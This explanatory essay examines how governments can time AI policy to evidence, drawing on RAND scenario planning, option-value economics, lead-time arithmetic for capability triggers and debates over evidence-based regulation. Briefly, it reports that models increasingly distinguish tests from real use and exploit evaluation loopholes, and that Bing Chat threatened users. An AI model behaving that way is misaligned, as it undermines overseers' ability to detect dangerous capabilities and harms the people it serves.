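# Timing AI policy to evidence: steady innovation funding and safety measures that depend on what is observed

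## What does it mean to match policy timing to evidence?

Governments deal with artificial intelligence (AI) by paying for research, restricting dangerous uses, protecting computer networks and helping people who lose work. Most of these measures take years to set up, so a government has to decide when to begin as well as what to do. The right time depends on how fast AI will advance, and experts' forecasts differ by decades.

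Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In early 2026, some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was about 2033. AI researchers in a large 2023 survey saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. A retraining program that opens in 2030 would come too late if the company leaders are right, but generations too early if labor isn't fully automated until 2116.

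Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, a US nonprofit that researches public policy, propose a way to act without settling the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they advise tying each kind of policy to its own kind of evidence. Security measures should depend on the capabilities AI systems have shown and how those affect existing defenses. Help for workers should depend on what happens in the labor market. Innovation investment, meaning public support for research, computing infrastructure and skilled people, should continue whatever the forecasts are.

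On this view, security measures and help for workers are contingent measures, which a government prepares in advance and which take effect only when specified evidence appears. A trigger is the observation that starts such a measure or a formal reassessment. When the evidence is measured on a scale, the threshold is the level it must cross. For example, a law might release retraining grants once unemployment in an occupation passes 8 percent, in which case the threshold is 8 percent and the trigger is the statistic that passes it. Each measure also has a lead time, which runs from the first warning until the measure works and includes the months officials spend measuring and deciding.

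### Three stages that can be years apart

Arguments about AI dates often treat three events as one. The first, which Sarma and colleagues call capability existence, happens when a system with the capability exists, most likely inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people have built the capability into widely used products and workflows, but society as a whole has not changed much yet. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at scale. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

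Several things can delay the move from one stage to the next. A company may withhold a system for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. After release, customers have to get approvals, sort out who is liable and reorganize their work, and anything physical needs machines as well as software. Electricity is the usual precedent. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same gap for AI. Software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. The gap could be decades or very short, and no one yet has a validated model of it.

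The stages matter for policy because different harms begin at different points. A model that can help somebody design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Workers are displaced on a large scale only once employers use the system. People who overlook these differences give inconsistent advice. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

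In the first stage, a capability can exist before anyone has a capability demonstration, which is evidence from a test or from real use that an AI system can do a particular task. A government that acts on demonstrations therefore can't act until its testers find something. Sarma and colleagues concede that the broad, real-world abilities that cause the most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

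### What counts as evidence in each domain

Evidence about security starts with capability tests, in which an evaluator gives a model a task and scores the result. For example, the evaluator might give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it can write a working attack. A high score does not settle much by itself. Assessing misuse requires measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's performance compared with the tools already available. If novices with a model complete a laboratory procedure no more often than novices with a search engine, the model gave them no uplift on that procedure, even if it scores well on biology exams.

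Sarma and colleagues want governments to judge new capabilities against existing safeguards and the attacker-defender balance, because practical obstacles can keep an impressive ability from changing the risk. A safeguard is any barrier that makes misuse harder, inside an AI model or outside it. Examples include a model's refusal to explain how to culture a virus and a DNA supplier's checks on who is ordering what. The attacker-defender balance is how much easier or harder it is to cause harm than to prevent or repair it, given the means on each side. A model that finds software flaws quickly shifts the balance toward attackers if repairs take months, but toward defenders if the people who maintain the software run the model first.

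AI companies did something close to this in 2025. Several tested new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies then released the models with additional safeguards. The companies acted on a possibility they could not exclude, which takes less evidence than demonstrating a capability, so a government that copied them would act earlier than the phrase "demonstrated capabilities" suggests.

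Sarma and colleagues group cybersecurity and biosecurity under security. The table separates them because their defenses differ, and it adds who can see the evidence.

| Domain | Evidence that matters | Who can observe it | When it appears | Action it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Demonstrated ability to find and exploit software flaws; movement in the attacker-defender balance | Developers and outside testers with early access; later, security teams that face real attacks | Test results before release; effects on real attacks afterward | Contingent measures, such as limits on access or faster repair of flaws |
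| Biosecurity | Uplift for people who lack expertise; whether existing safeguards still stop them | Developers, government evaluators and researchers who run trials with novices | Before release, if someone runs the tests | Contingent measures, such as stronger safeguards in models and at suppliers |
| Innovation | None that starts or stops the funding | Funding agencies can follow results | Results take years, and funding does not wait for them | Continuous investment in research, computing infrastructure and skilled people |
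| Employment | Job displacement, changes in wages, shifts in productivity | Statistical agencies, employers and benefit offices | After deployment, possibly years after | Contingent help, such as retraining and larger unemployment benefits |

In the security rows, the developer usually learns about a capability first. A government that wants to act on capabilities therefore needs trusted access to models before release and staff who can assess them, and both take time to arrange. For employment, governments already collect much of the data, but it arrives late. Innovation has no trigger in this scheme because research programs and training take years, and stopping and restarting them is costly.

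For security, training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, is a more convenient measure for governments than capability. Outsiders can observe it more easily, and regulators can write a numerical threshold into a rule. Sarma and colleagues keep it only as a supplement because the same amount of compute can produce different capabilities, developers can stay just under the threshold, and the key figures are often proprietary.

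### Forecasts as scenarios to prepare for

Forecasts still have some use. Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals by how robust they are. They give high ratings to the growth of compute, the scale of capital investment, and the general movement of estimates toward earlier dates (the Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020). They give the lowest rating to predictions of a specific year.

There are strong reasons to doubt forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It has not arrived yet, so nobody has a track record at predicting it. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. The 2047 and 2116 medians, 69 years apart, come from one survey that described machines able to do all human work in two different ways. The dates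 also keep changing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of a recurring survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. An agency that planned around the median would have to revise its plans with every wave.

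The alternative comes from defense planning. Military planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would require a lot of preparation. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to use AGI forecasts the same way, with AGI arriving in the next few years as one of the contingencies they plan for. They also object that an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether any available action would change that chance. A conditional forecast, such as how AI capabilities would develop differently under two investment policies, is more useful to someone choosing between those policies.

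Under the scenario approach, policymakers do not need to agree on an arrival date first, but they still need to consider probabilities. An agency with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on the early-arrival scenario, and that depends on how likely the scenario is and on the consequences of acting too early or too late.

### Signposts, triggers and the Thames

Planners had this idea long before they applied it to AI. RAND developed a version for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes it in five steps. An organization lists the important assumptions behind its plans, then identifies which could plausibly fail within the planning period. For those, it defines signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. It then chooses shaping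 actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if the failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway. Hedging preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until planners know more. One of the Army's own assumptions had been that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could think of several ways for that assumption to fail, and the one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, would not have looked like the most plausible.

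*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) applied the approach to water management, using the Dutch part of the Rhine delta as a test case. Its method combines signposts, triggers and tipping points. A trigger is the critical value at which a prepared action starts, and a tipping point is reached when an existing action no longer meets its objective. Planners map in advance which actions remain open after each tipping point. A rough date for a tipping point is enough for this planning, such as "within about 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60". Planners fully reassess the plan only when its critical assumptions are clearly no longer valid.

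London's flood defenses work in a similar way. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes how officials in England check indicators such as the condition of the defenses every five years, track projections of sea-level rise, and update the plan every ten years. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved the deadline for upgrades upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040. The chosen option must be working by 2070, so the plan allows thirty years of lead time after the decision.

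This shows that a public body can change its schedule in response to evidence, but not that London will flood less than it would have under a fixed plan. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works. The comparison also makes timing AI policy look easier than it is, because the sea rises slowly relative to a five-year check, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates within the year.

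Others have since applied the approach to AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues for adaptive risk management in government because there is no consensus on a single trajectory for AI through 2030. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and outside experts, some from RAND, discussed possible warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, and "no-regrets" actions the US government could take.

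### Investments for every scenario, and strategies that need a date

Sarma and colleagues identify a similar set of "no-regrets" actions, which they call robust. These investments make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method nobody uses today. For governments, they include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. They last because they build institutions and don't depend on a particular technology.

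Timeline-contingent strategies make sense only if AI moves at a certain speed. Aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume short timelines. A wait-and-see approach to workforce adjustment assumes long ones. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to say openly which assumption they are relying on, and to set triggers for a reassessment. They offer two examples: AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would undercut plans that assume a long timeline. (They are wary of going further and letting such an observation start a policy automatically.)

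Comparing the scheme with the table shows that it depends on forecasts more than it first appears to. Help for workers that follows observed job losses is at least partly a wait-and-see approach, so it relies on the assumption that disruption will take years. For security, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when building the capacity to test models. Only innovation investment and the other robust investments don't depend on a particular timeline. The contingent measures depend on some of those investments, because without evaluators and good statistics, no one would know when a trigger had been met.

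### Limits of the scheme

Sarma and colleagues concede that their categories overlap. One demonstration can raise a security concern and change investment priorities at the same time. A model that finds software flaws might be a threat to networks, a result of public research funding and a competitor to people who test software for a living. Under the scheme, each of these calls for a response at a different time. Sarma and colleagues defend the distinctions as helping to match the pace and character of a response to the development, which seems about right.

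The paper synthesizes public forecasting research, much of it from blogs, online forums and prediction platforms. It is not a systematic review and presents no newly collected data. It also does not test whether governments that time policies this way do better than governments that don't. The recommendations are mainly for the United States, and the analysis largely assumes that AI investment and progress continue. A long stagnation would change the conclusions, but the paper does not develop that scenario.

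They also disclose that language models did the primary drafting. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 generated the text. The human team reviewed and revised it over many rounds. The drafts contained outdated information, claims more confident than their sources, and wrong citations, including some to papers that did not exist. Each coauthor then checked every reference. The team noticed no systematic slant in the errors but could not exclude blind spots that the models share. This is a reason to check the factual claims against their sources, but it matters less for the scheme itself, because readers can assess that argument on its merits.

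The hardest limit is time. If the company leaders who expect AGI within a few years are right, Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to help. They see this as a reason to start immediately, with the work that agencies can finish quickly.

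## When should a government wait for evidence, and when must it act first?

A government that regulates AI early has to guess which harms will occur. Its rules may miss the real danger or keep useful products off the market. If it waits, it will know more, but the harm may occur before it acts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this the evidence dilemma. Every new technology poses it to some degree, but AI makes it harder because capabilities can change in months, while a new law or agency usually takes years.

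Whether it is worse for a government to act too early or too late on a given danger depends mostly on how much damage would happen before a late response took effect. An engineered pandemic could do far more damage in that time than a slow loss of clerical jobs.

### Planning for an early arrival

One common answer is to assume that advanced AI will arrive soon, because being unprepared is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this assumption. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators would have to improvise, and the country could lose ground to rivals with a more coherent strategy. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have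 paid early for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring, but it would have wanted those anyway.

One objection is that this comparison includes only inexpensive kinds of preparation and leaves out the harm premature regulation does. Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a startup out of business. Barriers to open-source development leave power with a few laboratories, and limits on AI tools can stop defenders from using them. Some research never happens, and no one can count the innovations that nobody pursued. Because these harms are spread out and come late, officials easily give them less weight than a disaster they can picture. The argument from unequal losses also sets no clear limit on precaution, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any extra spending on safety.

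The argument for waiting and the argument for acting first can both be right, because they concern different measures. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are worthwhile whether or not AI advances quickly, such as hiring evaluators. Those are the easy decisions. Officials most need help deciding on restrictions that would be vital if AI advances quickly and wasteful if it doesn't, such as a ban on releasing certain models, and the recommendation doesn't address those.

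### What an open choice is worth

Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they studied decisions to build on wild land. The original papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner might estimate the average benefits of the road and the forest, and build if the road's were larger. Henry proved that planners who work this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. They ignore the fact that the city can still cut down the forest later if it waits, but can't bring it back once it is felled.

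Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the Arrow and Fisher model in its simplest form. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns θ, the unknown fact that determines what the land is worth. Write B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserved land and B(1, θ) for that of developed land. A planner who will learn θ before choosing can expect

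E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}],

where E stands for the average over everything θ might be. A planner who has to choose on the averages can expect only

max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

Choosing after learning never does worse on average than choosing before, and the difference in average value is the option value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developed land will turn out to be worth either 10 or −6, with equal chances, and preserved land is worth 0. Developing now is worth 2 on average. A planner who waits to learn the value develops only in the good case and gets 5 on average. The option value is 3, so waiting is right unless a year of early development brings in more than 3.

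Delay has no value by itself. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, says three conditions must hold together for waiting to be worthwhile: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Fisher adds that the information is valuable only if the decision-maker is still free to act on it. A legislature that postpones an AI law for two years without paying for any testing in the meantime gains very little. Learning that a model is dangerous doesn't help either if a hundred thousand people have already downloaded it.

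In AI policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. Companies can't recover money spent complying with a rule that proves pointless, which is a reason to wait, but deaths from a pathogen can't be reversed either, which is a reason to act. The precautionary principle addresses only the risk of waiting. According to Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), it entered international treaties from the mid-1980s, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied it to threats of serious and irreversible damage, where a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for delay. Option value favors whichever course leaves more of the valuable choices open, so governments have to estimate which course that is in each case.

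### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a danger has a probability of 0.2 and would cost 100, and a measure that costs 10 prevents it completely. All of these numbers are invented. A government that acts now pays 10. One that never acts expects to lose 0.2 × 100, or 20. A government can also wait until it learns whether the danger is real and pay for the measure only if it is. By then it will have suffered some share of the harm, d. The expected cost of waiting is

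0.2 × (100d + 10) = 20d + 2.

Waiting costs less than acting now if d is below 0.4. At d = 0.1, waiting costs 4, less than half the cost of acting now. At d = 0.8, it costs 18, only slightly less than doing nothing.

Harms resemble the case of d = 0.1 if they build up slowly and later payments can largely compensate for them. If an occupation loses a few percent of its jobs each year, most of the losses are still to come when the trend appears in the statistics. Sudden layoffs across many occupations would not fit this case. An engineered pandemic is closer to d = 0.8, because the outbreak may be the first unmistakable evidence. The theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is too, because no one can recall the copies. Cyberattacks fall in between. Attackers usually cause many small losses before a very large one, which gives some warning, but a single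 attack on a power grid could do much of the damage at once.

In general, waiting is cheaper when d is less than c(1 − p)/(pH), where p is the probability, H the harm and c the cost of the measure. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.4 to 0.1. At a probability of 0.05, waiting is cheaper for any d. Two officials who disagree only about the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait.

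The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth for certain and at no cost, that the measure works perfectly, and that it costs the same later as now. A later program may cost more if officials assemble it in an emergency, or less if they design it with better knowledge. The example counts only the average loss, though a loss of 100 might ruin the people who bear it. It also treats the measure as permanent, but measures that are easy to undo are worth using earlier. If the government could recover half of the cost after learning that the danger was not real, acting now would cost 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 on average, and waiting would be better only below d = 0.2.

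### Learning from use and learning in the laboratory

The government in that example learns of the danger simply because time passes. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what changes if people discover harms only by using the technology.

In Gans's model, a planner decides how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also brings a harm h, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful and multiplies second-period results by δ, a number between 0 and 1, because they come later. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the rate of adoption, so adopting at 30 percent gives a 30 percent chance of discovery. There are no false alarms, and a period without bad news makes the planner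 more confident that AI is safe.

If the planner can withdraw AI later, the best policy is full adoption at once for any μ up to

(1 + δ)b / (h + δb).

With invented values of b = 1, h = 3 and δ = 0.9, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 33 percent. With learning, the limit rises to about 49 percent. Between the two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to know what to do in the second. The 49 percent figure uses a plus sign in the denominator of the formula for the limit, which follows from the payoffs in the proof, although Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign there.

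Permanent adoption changes the result. With the same numbers, full adoption at once is best only if the chance of harm is below about 21 percent. Above that, the planner starts on a smaller scale and expands if no harm appears. Even a mildly pessimistic planner may adopt a little to learn whether harm occurs.

The table gives Gans's general results, with an optimist defined as a planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harm at the outset.

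| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| From real-world use | Learning speeds up adoption | Slows it for an optimist; may speed it up for a pessimist |
| From laboratory study, as time passes | No effect | Slows it for an optimist; no effect for a pessimist |

The row on laboratory study shows the assumption made by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who recommended slower adoption in 2023. Gans reaches a different recommendation mainly by assuming that the knowledge comes from a different source. Where it comes from is a factual question, and the answer differs by domain. Effects on wages appear only after employers use AI, but before a model is released, evaluators can test how much it would help someone carry out a biological attack. It would be perverse to wait for real-world evidence of that risk, since that would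 mean waiting for an attack.

Gans limits the argument to harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and sets catastrophic risk aside. This limit matters because the model assumes that harm grows in proportion to adoption, so a small trial does little damage. That is plausible for misinformation but not for a capability that one malicious user could turn into a mass-casualty attack. The model is also purely theoretical, with no data on how quickly regulators notice harms or withdraw products.

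One of its less obvious results is that spending to limit the damage, such as on cybersecurity or social insurance, weakens the case for rapid adoption as a way to learn when learning comes from use and adoption is reversible. If the harm is smaller, finding out about it early is less valuable.

### How early a trigger has to fire

The share of harm that occurs before a government's response takes effect depends partly on lead time. If a capability is growing steadily, the trigger has to fire while the capability is still well below the dangerous level. The government can calculate how far below from the growth rate and the lead time.

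Suppose a capability doubles every D months and a measure needs L months to take effect. L months before the capability becomes dangerous, it is L/D doublings short of the dangerous level, which puts it at 2^(−L/D) of that level. The trigger for the measure must be set at or below that point. The percentages below assume that D is 4.7 months, one measured doubling time for AI's cyber capability. The measures are only examples of what might take L months.

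| Lead time | Possible measure | Level at which the trigger must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | An order under powers an agency already has | 55% of the dangerous level |
| 14 months | A new regulation under an existing law | 13% |
| 24 months | A new law and an office to enforce it | 3% |

A government that waits for a demonstration of the dangerous capability itself in effect assumes that L is zero. Governments that follow Sarma and colleagues' advice to base security measures on demonstrated capabilities therefore need to act when they see a weaker capability that is an early sign of the dangerous one.

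If evaluators test models only every six months, a capability can cross the trigger the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. A measure that takes 14 months then needs 20 months, so the trigger would have to be set at about 5 percent. The measure can also come too late if the government overestimates the doubling time. A trigger at 13 percent allows 14 months if the capability doubles every 4.7 months. If it actually doubles every three months, the government has about nine months and its measure arrives five months late.

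The arithmetic fails if the scale isn't exponential. "Thirteen percent of the dangerous level" is meaningful for a quantity such as the length of task a system can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need, but it means very little for an exam score. A model that answers 10 percent of the questions correctly isn't one-tenth as dangerous as a model that answers all of them, and exam scores often stay flat, then rise steeply and level off near the top. Capabilities can also appear abruptly, for instance when developers connect an existing model to better tools, and a trigger set below the dangerous level gives no warning if the capability jumps past both at once.

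Not knowing the dangerous level is probably the more serious problem, because nobody has observed the event that would define it. The formula can still show how much time officials lose if they overestimate it. If the real level is half of what they assumed, they lose one doubling time, or 4.7 months, however long the measure takes. If it is a tenth, they lose almost 16 months, and a trigger for a 14-month measure would fire after the capability had become dangerous. Officials can set the trigger lower to be safe, but each reduction means more false alarms, and at 3 percent of an uncertain level there may be little to observe. They can shorten the lead time without knowing the level, and cutting it from 24 months to 14 would offset an overestimate of more than a factor of four.

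### How much proof to demand

If a government acts at 13 percent of a dangerous level, many people would call its evidence speculative. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about future risks from advanced models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

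Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof can become a reason for delay and can make the proof itself harder to get. They point to tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case an industry paid for slanted research and told the public there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. To show how similar the rhetoric is, they print a 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter about the California bill side by side, and invite readers to guess which is which.

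The comparison proves less than it seems to because it includes only cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms, where people who asked for more evidence were right and have since been forgotten. "The evidence is too uncertain to justify drastic action" can be true of one technology and false of another. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its claims.

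Their stronger argument is that if a government demands proof of harm before it will require disclosure, the companies that hold the proof have a strong incentive to withhold it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the behavior but never published an explanation of the cause, and no law required one. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the hazards they discover, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

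Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document their risk assessments. Poor understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The paper lists 15 goals for process regulation. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

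This argument holds up well for registration and incident reports, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. It is weaker for the requirements further down the list. An independent risk assessment takes time and money, and allowing courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors goes beyond gathering information because it changes who pays when something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items voluntarily. Those promises are reassuring about the leading developers but provide little evidence about a newcomer that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply. They also don't estimate what the 15 requirements would cost together.

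The best argument on the other side is about marginal risk, which extends the idea of uplift to harms of every kind. Where AI adds nothing to an existing danger, a rule for AI costs something and prevents nothing, so a government that doesn't check can easily regulate the wrong thing. But the amount of evidence needed can't be the same for every rule. If the choice is now or never, the earlier measure that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking once the danger is more than 10 percent likely. An official who waited until the danger was more likely than not would fail to act in many cases where acting was better. If the measure cost 60, the threshold would be 60 percent, and the same official would act too soon. Bommasani and colleagues are right to ask for more evidence when a policy is harder to reverse. They should also ask for less when the possible harm is greater, which the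 sentence about "highly committal" policies doesn't mention.

The dispute has since narrowed. In July 2025 Bommasani, all sixteen earlier co-authors and three more researchers acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and listed outside affiliations with AI companies. They argued that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it. Their proposals include incentives for testing models before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices to governments and the public, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues call much of this process regulation.

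They still differ over how to decide which companies the rules cover. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying entirely on training compute or cost, which are poor guides to risk. Casper and colleagues consider them good enough for a registration requirement until governments can evaluate models themselves. Their remaining disagreement over substantive rules is harder to settle, and neither group explains how to decide whether to impose a costly restriction when the harm would be severe and might itself be the first solid evidence.

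### Building the power to regulate before using it

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments treat acquiring regulatory capacity and using it as separate decisions. Bullock (2026) calls this approach "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but would build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information needed to regulate well later.

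The argument in Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, rests on five assumptions:

- Transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- How and when it will arrive, and how best to govern it, are very uncertain.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
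- Building the capacity to govern takes so long that a government which waits for certainty may run out of time.

The argument depends largely on the last assumption, which the arithmetic of lead times supports. In the earlier example, with d at 0.8, waiting cost 18 and acting now cost 10. Suppose that spending 2 on preparation lets the government respond faster, so that d falls to 0.1. Preparing and then waiting costs 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than either. The numbers are again invented, and the result depends on how much time the preparation saves. If it only brought d down to 0.3, preparing and then waiting would cost 10, the same as acting now.

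Their proposals include protection for whistleblowers, reporting requirements, secure ways for governments to share information, and legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They also want voluntary security standards for model weights and better ways for governments to hire technical experts. Bullock cites the UK's AI Security Institute as a success and reports that it gets ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

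Winter and Bullock expect the measures they list to place a negligible burden on companies, with taxpayers bearing the costs. That seems right for whistleblower protection, but their list also includes mandatory government testing before release, which could delay a product for weeks or months. They also argue that if transformative AI may be near, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds of a good outcome is worth the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning, which has no stopping point, and a finance ministry could reasonably ask which measures to fund first.

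One current example is AI research carried out by AI systems. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination. They wanted the government to be able to slow the research, but did not ask it to do so. IFP, a US think tank, assessed the request and found good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. It found that how much automation would speed up AI development, and how dangerous that would be, was much less clear, but still concluded that some preparation was warranted.

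Libertarians object that governments seldom leave a power unused. Bullock describes their worry as agencies imagining problems that justify using it, and he concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new authority. He replies that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, and companies would then be better off with a government that could respond competently and in a targeted way. This argument is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about politics, and it supports information-gathering more strongly than standing powers to block a release.

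Advocates of precaution object that capacity alone does not prevent harm, and that a government should regulate now if the benefits of strict regulation already outweigh the harm from slower innovation. Bullock accepts this conclusion for anyone confident that the benefits are greater, but answers that radical optionality would still improve on the status quo. Winter and Bullock add that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate when the risks are unclear, and that strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight.

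Neither answer deals with a danger that develops faster than a legislature can act. A government might have excellent evaluators who see the danger coming and still need a year to pass a law. To avoid that delay, the legislature would have to give an agency real powers in advance, with conditions on when it may use them. Delegating more power would ease the precautionary critics' worries but give the libertarians more reason to object.

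## Why keep innovation funding steady when forecasts change?

Innovation investment is the one part of the RAND scheme that has no trigger. Sarma and colleagues want it to continue without interruption, whether the latest forecast puts AGI in 2029 or 2060. They argue that a research program needs years before it produces much. A country has experienced researchers only if it trained students years earlier, and a computing center takes a long time to buy and build. The benefits also compound, because trained people train others and later projects build on earlier results. A country that cuts a program when forecasts move AGI later, then revives it when they move AGI earlier, pays for the same groundwork twice and may fall behind countries that kept funding theirs.

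Sarma and colleagues cite no study for this. Their argument also doesn't establish how much to spend, because a government could fund AI research at the same trivial level for thirty years. Evidence on the amount has to come from elsewhere, such as a 2024 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which a co-author describes in the Cobb County Courier's *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*. The paper attributes more than 20 percent of US productivity growth since World War II to government research, and nearly a quarter of the later slowdown to the decline in that spending after the 1960s. Those gains came from civilian agencies, whereas the Defense Department paid for much of the early work on AI. The estimate also concerns the amount of money, so it can't show that spending the same total unevenly would have achieved less.

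Forecasts should influence what public money buys, even if the total doesn't change, because the benefits of innovation funding take time to compound. If AGI arrives in 2029, a doctoral program that opens in 2027 will produce its first graduates too late to affect how that happens, while a team of evaluators hired this year could still be useful.

### What happens to a lab when the money stops

The best evidence on funding interruptions comes from biomedicine, where late paperwork has produced something close to an experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of biomedical research, awards renewable grants that last several years. Sometimes a renewal is late, and a lab that will eventually get its money has to manage without it for a while. Tham, in *Science, interrupted*, found that these labs cut their overall spending by 50 percent from three months before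 the delay until a year after it, and by more than 90 percent in the worst month. Most of the cuts were to staff pay. Labs that held other grants coped better.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked university payment records to tax and earnings data to trace what happened to lab staff. They compared how outcomes changed over time for people in labs whose renewal came more than 30 days late and for people in labs whose funding continued. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups. In labs with a single main grant, a gap made people 3 percentage points (40 percent) more likely to no longer be working in the US. Roughly half of the extra leavers appear to have left the country for good. Those who still had US jobs earned 20 percent less than people whose labs had no gap.

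Tham and colleagues found that late renewals had no effect in labs with several grants. That is hard to explain if labs with late renewals lost people only because they were weaker to begin with. The result fits the simpler account that people leave when nobody can pay them.

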